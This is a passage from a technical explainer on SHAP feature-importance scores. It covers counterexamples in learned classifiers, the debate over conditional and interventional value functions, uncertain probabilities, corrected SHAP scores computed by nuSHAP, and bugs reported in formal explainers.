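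The model still has kinks where the pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to remove them by replacing the function with polynomials in narrow strips around the kinks. The polynomials have to match the function and its derivatives at the edges of the strips, and they have to preserve the averages so that the scores stay the same. This argument gives a model that can be differentiated any chosen number of times, though they do not write the model out.

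A simpler example confirms the claim. With the same two features and the same instance, the polynomial

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)^2\left[\tfrac32 - 9(x_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

can be differentiated without limit. It equals 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. Since $(x_1-1)^2$ and $(x_2-1)^2$ each average 1/3, the output averages $1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac32 = \tfrac32$ when $x_2 = 1$, and $1 + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac32 - 3\right) = \tfrac12$ when nothing is fixed. The coalition values and scores are the same as before.

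Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent misleading scores. As with the trees, the score of exactly zero depends on precisely chosen numbers, but the reversed ranking does not. If we change the 9 in the polynomial to 8, $x_1$ scores −1/18 and $x_2$ scores 4/9, so $x_2$ still ranks higher.

### Classifiers learned from data

Huang and Marques-Silva also looked for reversed rankings in classifiers learned from data. In their first study, they trained decision trees on six public data sets with binary features and converted them into circuits to compute exact scores. They later examined two decision trees published by other researchers and five decision diagrams of their own, built from data sets. All the scores assume that every input is equally likely.

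| Classifier | Features | Instances | Irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree for corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% |
| Tree for mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% |
| Tree for 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% |
| Tree for xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% |
| Tree for mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| Tree for par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% |
| Published tree for a medical diagnosis | 9 | 768 | 19.7% |
| Published tree for the ripeness of fruit | 6 | 486 | 16.9% |
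| Five decision diagrams | 6 or 8 | 66 to 200 each | 11.5% to 33.3% |

Across the first six trees, the ranking is reversed in 995 of 3,200 instances, or 31%, compared with 10% for all functions of four features. For corral and xd6, irrelevant features fill most of the top two or three places in about a quarter of instances. This happens in 1.2% of instances for 3of9 and never for the other three trees.

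One of the xd6 instances has nine features, of which only the fourth and sixth are 1, and the tree rejects it. These two features are irrelevant, but they have higher scores than six of the seven relevant ones. The ranking fits a rule that accepts an input if features 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 are all 1. The fifth feature has the highest score, and under that rule, changing it to 1 would be enough for the input to be accepted. The fourth and sixth features score highly because they bring the input close to acceptance. If any one of features 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 were changed, the input would still be rejected, so those features have low scores although they are relevant.

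Relevant features with a score of zero are much rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva found none in the first six trees and report two instances in the medical tree. In both, the patient's residential zone scores zero although it belongs to an abductive explanation, while gender is irrelevant but has a non-zero score. These instances count as I4, but gender scores only 0.0004 in one and −0.0003 in the other, compared with 0.137 for the highest-scoring feature.

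The same tree produces a reversed ranking with larger scores. For one patient, age together with either vomiting or residential zone guarantees the prediction. Vomiting and zone each score 0.045, but petechiae (small spots on the skin) score −0.143 although they are irrelevant. The patient has no petechiae, which makes the predicted diagnosis less likely until we know enough about the other features. A doctor who read the ranking as a list of what the prediction depends on would look at the wrong symptom.

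These rates are high enough that reversed rankings should be taken seriously, but they are hard to apply to other models. The classifiers are small, and names like "mux6" (multiplexer) and "par5+5" (parity) suggest that several of the data sets come from artificial logical rules. The eight trees were tested on every possible input, so combinations that never occur in reality count as much as common ones. The decision diagrams were tested on rows of actual data, but their scores were still computed assuming a uniform distribution.

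The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues includes larger models, such as boosted trees and a neural network for images. However, it compares the SHAP library's rankings with those of an alternative score, and does not count how often the six issues occur in exact scores. Counting them is difficult for larger models partly because it can be hard to determine whether a feature is relevant. This takes polynomial time for decision trees, but is NP-complete for deterministic and decomposable circuits, even though their exact SHAP scores are easy to compute.

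## Which choices outside the model change an exact score?

An exact SHAP score depends on the assumed input distribution and on how missing features are filled in, and the model determines neither. Changing either one gives different scores for the same prediction, and these are just as exact. The critics computed most of their exact scores by assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

### A model with a copied feature

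Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2, and the instance being explained is (1,1).

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of $x_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Value of $x_2$ alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 |

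The two variants differ only in the value they assign to the feature set $\{x_2\}$. If we learn that $x_2 = 1$, we also know that $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional value is 1. The interventional value is the average of the outputs for (1,1) and (0,1), which is 1/2.

In this example, conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Interventional SHAP gives that feature zero, but does so by running the model on (0,1), an input that never occurs.

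### The argument for interventional scores

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. In their example, a person's age affects their work experience, but typing a different age into a form leaves the entry for experience unchanged. To find out how an input affects the output, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they usually do. This is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and it leads to the interventional value function. It requires no knowledge of how age and experience affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation involved is between the model's inputs and its output.

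Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right definition, and that estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes SHAP worse. They support this with experiments on linear models, in which conditional scores were further than interventional ones from $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the contribution they take as correct. But this formula is the interventional score for a linear model, so the experiments can show how far the two variants differ but not which one is better.

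Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional scores can change drastically with small changes in the data. Suppose the distribution is a data set in which no other row shares a feature value with the instance, as often happens with continuous measurements. Fixing any single feature then leaves only the instance, so the first feature fixed gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Every feature comes first equally often, so all the scores are equal, even those of features the model ignores. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values, instead of identical ones, avoids this, but then the scores depend on how similar the values have to be.

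That problem arises because a finite data set represents a continuous distribution poorly. Another of their examples uses the model $100x_1 + x_2$ and has only three possible inputs, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), all equally likely. Changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. Yet the conditional score of $x_2$ is about 16.1 at (1,0) and −7.9 at (1,1), because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only with $x_1 = 1$, which adds 100 to the output. The interventional scores at these two inputs are −2/3 and 1/3. A user who read the conditional scores as a description of the model would conclude that raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

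### The argument for conditional scores

Interventional scores depend on how the model behaves for inputs that never occur. To see how much, take any model that outputs 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), and let $a$ and $b$ be its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). If $x_2$ is again a copy of $x_1$, the interventional scores at (1,1) are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 + b - a}{4}.$$

All such models make the same predictions on real data, and both of their conditional scores are always 1/4. But the interventional scores are 1/2 and 0 for the model that outputs $x_1$, and 0 and 1/2 for the one that outputs $x_2$. With $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, the interventional scores are 3/2 and −1. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) never occur in training, so training does not push the model toward sensible outputs there.

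Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this argument for models in general in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, where the *data manifold* is the part of the input space where real data lie. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero after retraining, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can make a biased model look fair by exploiting its behaviour on inputs outside the data distribution.

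In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally all lie close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features lie close to the opposite value instead. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and about two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional scores had a far lower error rate. The interventional method mixes an instance with values from random other points, which often creates a new outlier, so its scores measured how the model responds to outliers that the method had created.

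These results favour conditional scores for a task whose correct answer is determined by the data. The first five features are the correct answer because of how Frye and colleagues generated the outliers, regardless of how the detector uses its inputs. Janzing and colleagues instead took their correct answer from the model's coefficients. Each group therefore judged success by a standard that suits the variant it defends.

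### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the application. Interventional scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data. For a linear model, we can see exactly how the two diverge. In one of their examples, the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, all features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the instance is (1,1,1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional scores are

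$$1, \qquad 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the two correlated features end up with 2.5 each, although their coefficients differ.

Applicants who want to know what would change a bank's decision need scores that are true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional scores. This is expected because the log-odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score is exactly how much replacing it with its average lowers the log-odds.

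A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares less about the particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones. Conditional scores share the credit within the group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by interventional scores. However, interventional scores also did better with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

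Later work largely accepts that both variants are useful. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends interventional scores for explaining a model and conditional scores for exploring relationships in the data, but notes that correlated features cause problems for both. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that it is usually "ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They propose that studies report their value function and reference.

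The disagreement continues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts that interventional scores have "a principled causal reading" but builds its method on conditional ones, noting that interventional scores can inflate the importance of correlated features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, two of whom had joined Janzing in arguing for interventional scores, propose a compromise. Their *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the intervention but discards inputs that lie too far from the data. In the copied-feature example, this method discards (1,0) and (0,1), so the unused feature $x_2$ gets 1/4 again.

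The choice of Shapley variant may affect users' confidence more than the accuracy of their decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No variant reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. But with conditional scores, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high as without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such confidence could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. The study is weaker evidence about exact conditional scores, because participants saw estimates and the conditional estimates were among the least accurate. On average, they identified the same top feature as a slower reference method in only 63% of cases.

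### Which features share the score

A Shapley value also depends on which features count as players. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues object to conditional SHAP partly because a redundant feature changes the scores of the others. They call the choice between the two SHAP variants a "catch-22".

For the classifier $A \text{ AND } B$ at (1,1), where $A$ and $B$ are independent fair bits, each feature scores 3/8, as in the first section. Adding a feature $C$ that always copies $B$ changes the conditional scores to 5/12 for $A$ and 1/6 each for $B$ and $C$. The model and its predictions are unchanged, but $A$ now ranks above $B$, and $B$ and $C$ together score less than $B$ did alone. This happens because $A$ contributes more when it is added after $B$'s value is known, and $A$ now does so in a larger share of the orderings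 because $C$ also gives that value.

If $B$ is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different scores depending on whether they include both features. Interventional SHAP avoids this as long as the model ignores $C$, because $C$ then scores zero and the other scores stay at 3/8.

The list of features to score can include features that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts a person's risk of dying within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it got non-zero conditional scores and the scores of the other features shrank. This can help detect bias by revealing that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its developers left out.

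A change of players also explains why Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional scores violate additivity. In their example, a feature $y$ scores 22.5 in one model and 0 in another, but 13.25 in the sum of the two. They treated each separate model as having a single feature. If both features count as players throughout, $y$ scores 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25, as additivity requires.

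Some researchers use causal knowledge to decide how to divide credit among redundant features. *Asymmetric* Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes join before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to models with many genes. In the copied-feature example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the conditional scores become 1/2 and 0 because $x_1$ always joins first. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they become 0 and 1/2, even though the model uses only $x_1$. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

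### Reference inputs and background data

Baseline SHAP requires the user to choose a reference input instead of a distribution. The paper classifier from the circuit section, fg AND (dtr OR (nf AND na)), accepts a paper that follows the guidelines (fg) and has a new framework (nf) and nice applications (na) but no deep theoretical result (dtr). The table gives this paper's exact baseline scores for three reference papers.

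| Reference paper | fg | dtr | nf | na | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the four properties | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Follows the guidelines only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Follows the guidelines and has a deep result | 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The lack of a deep result gets a score of zero when the reference paper also lacks one. It gets the largest score when the reference is a paper accepted for its deep result, because removing that result leads to rejection unless the new framework and the applications have already been added.

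A feature that has the same value in the instance and the reference always scores zero. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as an advantage. If a bank rejects an applicant, comparing the applicant with a reference of the same age attributes the whole difference in the model's output to features the applicant could change, such as education. That reference would be a bad choice for an auditor, since age would score zero even if the model discriminated by age.

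Interventional SHAP averages baseline scores over a background data set, so the result depends on which rows that set contains. Suppose a linear credit model favours high incomes, and an applicant earns $50,000. The income score is negative if the background is all applicants and they earn $60,000 on average, but positive if it is rejected applicants who earn $40,000 on average. Both scores are correct, but they are relative to different groups.

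The exact score also depends on whether the software fills in the missing features with values from one row or draws each from a separate row. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ at (1,1), when the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1) in equal numbers. Filling in from one row gives an average output of 1/2 and a score of 1/4 for each feature. Drawing from separate rows treats the features as independent, which lowers the average to 1/4 and raises each score to 3/8.

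Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that, for models that predict quantities, a poorly chosen baseline can distort both the size and the sign of an attribution. A weather model has no natural equivalent of a blank input, so its users have to decide what an ordinary state of the atmosphere is.

### Uncertain probabilities

Even a user who has settled on a value function and assumes independent features rarely knows the features' true probabilities. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, study how much this matters. One of their examples is a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features $x$, $y$ and $z$ is 1. At the instance (0,0,0), the score of $z$ is

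$$\phi_z = \frac{p_z}{6}\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_x p_y),$$

where $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the probabilities that the features are 1. The classifier treats the three features alike, and they all have the same value in the instance, so any difference between their scores comes from the probabilities. With $p_x = p_y = 1/2$ and $p_z = 3/4$, $z$ ranks first with 1/4, while $x$ and $y$ score 3/16 each. If $p_z$ is 1/4 instead, $z$ ranks last with 1/12, and the others score 7/48. The value $z = 0$ says more about the prediction when most inputs have $z = 1$.

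Cifuentes and colleagues propose giving each probability a range and reporting the lowest and highest score a feature can have. The score is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur when every probability is at one end of its range. If $p_x$ lies between 1/3 and 1/2, $p_y$ is 1 and $p_z$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the score of $z$ lies between 5/36 and 8/27.

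With $n$ features, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of endpoints to check. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, whose scores are easy to compute for any single product distribution. The same holds for deciding whether a score can be zero, or whether it can be positive for some probabilities and negative for others.

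One test of the approach used a decision tree that predicts whether house values in a Californian district are above average from eight features, each reduced to two values. To simulate limited knowledge, each probability was estimated from five random samples of the data, and the spread of the estimates was used as its range. For one district, closeness to the ocean and median income were always the top two features when each sample held 0.4% of the data, or about 80 districts. Income came first in 4 of the 256 combinations of range endpoints, and closeness to the ocean came first in the rest. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always came first.

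The ranking of two features can be certain even when their ranges overlap. In the same district, the range for the age of the houses overlapped with those of three other features, but age outranked all three at every combination of probabilities because the scores rise and fall together. We therefore have to compare two features by the difference between their scores under the same probabilities.

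In four of 20 randomly chosen districts, the top three features still depended on the probabilities when each sample contained 6.4% of the data. The complete ranking still depended on them in ten districts, even with samples of 12.8%. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the individual probabilities. They also assume that features such as longitude, latitude and income are independent, which adds further error.

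## Can a different value function repair the scores?

Huang and Marques-Silva first argued that their counterexamples refuted the use of Shapley values to explain predictions. The critics have since narrowed their claim, and Létoffé and colleagues accept the Shapley formula but blame the value function, which averages the model's outputs. Because of this averaging, predictions for unrelated inputs can change the scores, as in the college example. If the averaging is the problem, a value function that ignores those predictions should fix it.

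### What the critics require

Létoffé and colleagues want a value function to have three properties. The first is value independence, introduced in the college example, which requires the scores to stay the same if we rename the outputs other than the prediction. Its strong form requires the scores to stay the same even if we merge some of those outputs, as long as none of them becomes equal to the prediction. The second property is that a feature must score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The third, which they call *numerical neutrality*, is that the value function must work for classes that are not numbers, such as "cat" and "dog".

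An average of outputs has none of these properties. Recoding the output as 1 if it equals the prediction and 0 otherwise provides value independence and numerical neutrality. But if a Boolean classifier accepts the instance, recoding leaves its outputs unchanged, so the accepted paper from the circuit section would still get −9/64 for its lack of a deep theoretical result (dtr), although that feature is irrelevant.

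### Guarantees instead of averages

The critics' solution is to give a coalition credit only if it settles the prediction:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Inserting this function into the Shapley formula gives the *corrected SHAP score*. The new function takes the coalition values computed from the recoded outputs, keeps every value of 1, and rounds all smaller values down to 0. For numerical outputs, the guarantee allows the same tolerance as the definition of relevance.

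For a classifier, value independence and numerical neutrality follow directly, because the definition depends only on whether an output equals the prediction. The relevance requirement also holds. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so a feature's marginal contribution is 1 if it makes an insufficient set sufficient and 0 otherwise. If adding feature $i$ makes an insufficient set $S$ sufficient, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation, which must include $i$, since otherwise $S$ would already have been sufficient. Only relevant features can therefore contribute. Conversely, every relevant feature belongs to some abductive explanation, and adding it to the rest of that explanation makes the set sufficient. Its score is positive because no contributions are negative.

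A corrected score is the probability that a feature completes the guarantee when features are added in random order. The scores add up to 1 unless the model's output is constant.

The only abductive explanation for the accepted paper is that it follows the guidelines (fg), has a new framework (nf) and has nice applications (na). Adding the last of these three features guarantees acceptance, so each scores 1/3, while dtr scores 0.

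The other counterexamples disappear too. In the college tree, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. For the warning lamp, each of the three working sensors scores 1/3 and the irrelevant switch scores 0.

The idea comes from research on voting power. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a committee member's power by the chance of being "critical to the success of a winning coalition". Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. It passes only if the largest shareholder and at least one other support it. The largest shareholder has power 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each, although one has 49 times as many votes as the other. In the critics' version, the features are the voters, and a coalition wins if it guarantees the prediction.

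### Estimating corrected scores with nuSHAP

For deterministic and decomposable circuits, corrected scores are harder to compute than ordinary ones. A feature is relevant exactly when its corrected score is non-zero, so an algorithm that computes the scores also decides which features are relevant. Deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits, so Létoffé and colleagues conclude that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard. They have a polynomial-time algorithm for models given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, but a table for $n$ binary features has $2^n$ rows. A 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues describes exact computation of the corrected scores as an open research topic and reports no polynomial-time algorithm for more compact models.

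Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with the program nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva still described as a prototype in July 2026. It uses a sampling algorithm that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. Much like the estimator of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the algorithm averages each feature's contributions over random orders. With the new value function, the coalition's value changes only once in each order, from 0 to 1, so a feature's estimated score is the share of sampled orders in which adding it completes the guarantee.

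The user chooses a maximum error and the probability of exceeding it. Marques-Silva and colleagues set these to 0.0015 and 1.5%, which requires at most about 660,000 orders by the usual normal approximation. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is exactly zero however few orders the program draws. A relevant feature that completes the guarantee very rarely can also get an estimate of zero.

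The program must check whether each coalition it evaluates guarantees the prediction. This is easy for some models, including decision trees and deterministic and decomposable circuits. For complex models, checking all possible inputs takes too long, so nuSHAP checks only the rows of a sample. A coalition counts as sufficient if no row with a different prediction agrees with the instance on every feature in the coalition. This check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features.

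Marques-Silva and colleagues demonstrate this on the four-feature tree from *The Explanation Game*, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the prediction for (1,1,1,1). Suppose the features join in the order $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$. The first three don't guarantee the prediction, because the row (1,0,1,1) matches the instance on all three but has a different prediction. Adding $x_2$ excludes this row and guarantees the prediction. Averaged over all orders, $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 1/2 each.

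Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the sample-based scores are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". A small sample can bring back the original problem. Suppose the only rejected paper in the sample breaks the guidelines but has all three other properties. It differs from our accepted paper in fg and dtr, so fixing either feature excludes it. Both features then score 1/2, although dtr is irrelevant in the full model. Drawing more feature orders would not help, because the error comes from rows missing from the sample.

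### The comparison with the SHAP library

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP library on 11 data sets to find out how much the choice matters in practice. They explained 50 randomly chosen predictions per data set, or 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each explanation, they recorded the inputs that the library sampled and gave the same inputs to nuSHAP.

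Their measure of agreement was *rank-biased overlap*, which compares the top of two rankings. With their settings, it is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{1}{2^d} \cdot \frac{\text{number of features that both rankings have in their top } d}{d}.$$

Half the weight goes to agreement on the first feature and a quarter to agreement on the top two. Identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for the iris data, which have only four features. Two random rankings of $n$ features score about $1.78/n$ on average, or 0.41 for iris. The table shows the results when features are ranked by the absolute value of the library's scores.

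| Data set | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings | SHAP library, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
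| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. Their averages support this only for MNIST, where the overlap never exceeded 0.06. On the other ten data sets, the mean overlap ranges from 1.7 times the level expected by chance on corral to about 40 times on dna. On iris, two rankings with different top features can score at most 0.44, so the mean of 0.84 implies that the two programs agreed on the top feature for at least about 80% of the predictions.

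With these settings the overlap cannot exceed 0.97, which explains why it is never 1, a result they also find surprising. It reached that maximum on corral and mux6, so for at least one prediction in each data set the top five features were identical and in the same order. Agreement is still far from complete. On coil2000, for example, a mean overlap of 0.08 implies that the programs rarely chose the same top feature.

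A low overlap does not show which program is wrong. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the differences to the SHAP library because nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead". That guarantee holds only if importance is judged by relevance, and here it covers only the sampled inputs. The comparison is cleanest for corral and mux6, whose samples contained almost all 64 possible inputs. The MNIST samples averaged about 2,900 images, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

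Ties also reduce the overlap. Corrected scores are often exactly equal, as they are for the accepted paper, and their order then depends on sampling error. On MNIST, the 784 scores add up to 1, so they average about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error of 0.0015. Unless a few pixels account for most of the total, much of the pixel ranking could be noise.

nuSHAP was faster on six data sets and slower on five. But it reused inputs that the SHAP library had already generated, so its times probably exclude the cost of running the model on them.

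### Other ways to combine abductive explanations

Other researchers compute feature scores directly from the list of abductive explanations. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed *formal feature attribution* in 2023. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024), Biradar, Izza and colleagues showed that its two variants correspond to known measures of voting power, and studied a third measure. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, compare these with several alternatives:

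- *Holler-Packel*: the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature.
- *Deegan-Packel*: every explanation gets the same credit and divides it equally among its features.
- *Responsibility*: 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.
- *Banzhaf*: the share of coalitions of the other features for which adding the feature completes the guarantee.
- *Coverage*: the share of all inputs that match the instance on some explanation containing the feature.

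One of their examples has the same formula as the paper classifier and corresponds to a paper with all four properties. The abductive explanations for that paper are {fg, dtr} and {fg, nf, na}.

| Score | fg | dtr | nf | na |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
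| Coverage | 5/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Corrected SHAP | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Ordinary SHAP, uniform distribution | 83/192 | 27/192 | 11/192 | 11/192 |

For responsibility, Létoffé and colleagues list values half as large as those shown here, which do not fit their definition. Every feature is relevant for this paper, and ordinary and corrected SHAP rank the features in the same order.

The simpler measures can produce odd rankings. Suppose the abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Holler-Packel gives 1/3 to feature 1 and 2/3 to feature 2, although feature 1 guarantees the prediction by itself. The corrected SHAP scores are 17/21 and 3/70. Responsibility ignores how many explanations a feature appears in. Suppose instead that feature 1 appears in one explanation of size two, while feature 2 appears in ten of size three. Responsibility ranks feature 1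 higher, with 1/2 against 1/3, whereas the corrected SHAP scores rank feature 2 higher, with 5/14 against 4/21.

The result can also depend on whether we use abductive or contrastive explanations, even though each set determines the other. The contrastive explanations for the paper with all four properties are {fg}, {dtr, nf} and {dtr, na}. If we apply the Holler-Packel rule to these, dtr scores 2/3 and overtakes fg, which scores 1/3.

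Corrected SHAP scores are the same whether we fix features or release them. If we reverse the order in which features are fixed and release them instead, the feature that completed the guarantee is the one whose release first makes a different prediction possible. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so a feature's probability of being the decisive one is the same in both cases. Banzhaf scores share this property, but they do not add up to a fixed total. Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel scores require only the list of abductive explanations, whereas Shapley and Banzhaf scores may require examining exponentially many larger sufficient sets.

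### What corrected scores leave out

Corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature's value raised or lowered the output. They also add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the average. For the accepted paper, the corrected score for dtr is zero, so it no longer shows that lacking a deep result was a disadvantage on average.

The scores also don't show how large one feature's effect is relative to another's. In the model $100x_1 + x_2$ with two independent binary features, the effect of $x_1$ is 100 times as large as that of $x_2$. For the instance (1,1), each feature scores 1/2 if the outputs have to be exactly equal. If the tolerance is at least 1 but below 100, fixing $x_1$ alone keeps the output within the tolerance, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

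Corrected scores depend only on which inputs are possible, not on how probable they are. This removes the uncertainty about feature probabilities from the previous section, but it also lets a rare input count as much as a common one. Consider a classifier with 20 binary features that outputs $x_1$, except that it outputs 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and every other feature is 1. For the instance in which all features are 1, the prediction is guaranteed only if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fixed. Each gets a corrected score of 1/2, although $x_2$ matters for only one input in about a million. Under the uniform distribution, the ordinary SHAP score of $x_2$ is about 0.05, compared with 0.50 for $x_1$.

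Corrected scores also generally cannot be added across models. The Shapley value still satisfies the additivity axiom, but the corrected value function of a sum of models is generally not the sum of their value functions. For example, at (1,1), with the value function that requires equal outputs, the two features score 1 and 0 in the model $x_1$ and 1/2 each in the model $x_2 - x_1$. These scores add up to 3/2 and 1/2, but the sum of the models is $x_2$, where the features score 0 and 1. An algorithm therefore cannot compute the corrected scores of a boosted model by adding up the scores of its trees, as it can with ordinary SHAP scores.

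### Bugs in formal explainers

A corrected score is reliable only if the test for whether a coalition guarantees the prediction is reliable. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2025), a case study of PyXAI, reports errors in that program's logical explanations for tree-based models. Some explanations did not guarantee the prediction, and many others contained unnecessary features.

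PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They confirmed one bug, in which the program mishandled tied votes in two-class random forests and sometimes gave wrong explanations. They fixed it and noted that such cases did not look frequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

PyXAI's developers attributed the other discrepancies to different definitions. Huang and colleagues explain a prediction by the exact values of features, whereas PyXAI uses the conditions that the trees test. PyXAI also relies on a *domain theory*, a set of rules about how these conditions are connected. For example, a number above 30 is also above 5. The developers said that some of the reported errors do not occur if the user applies this theory, as intended.

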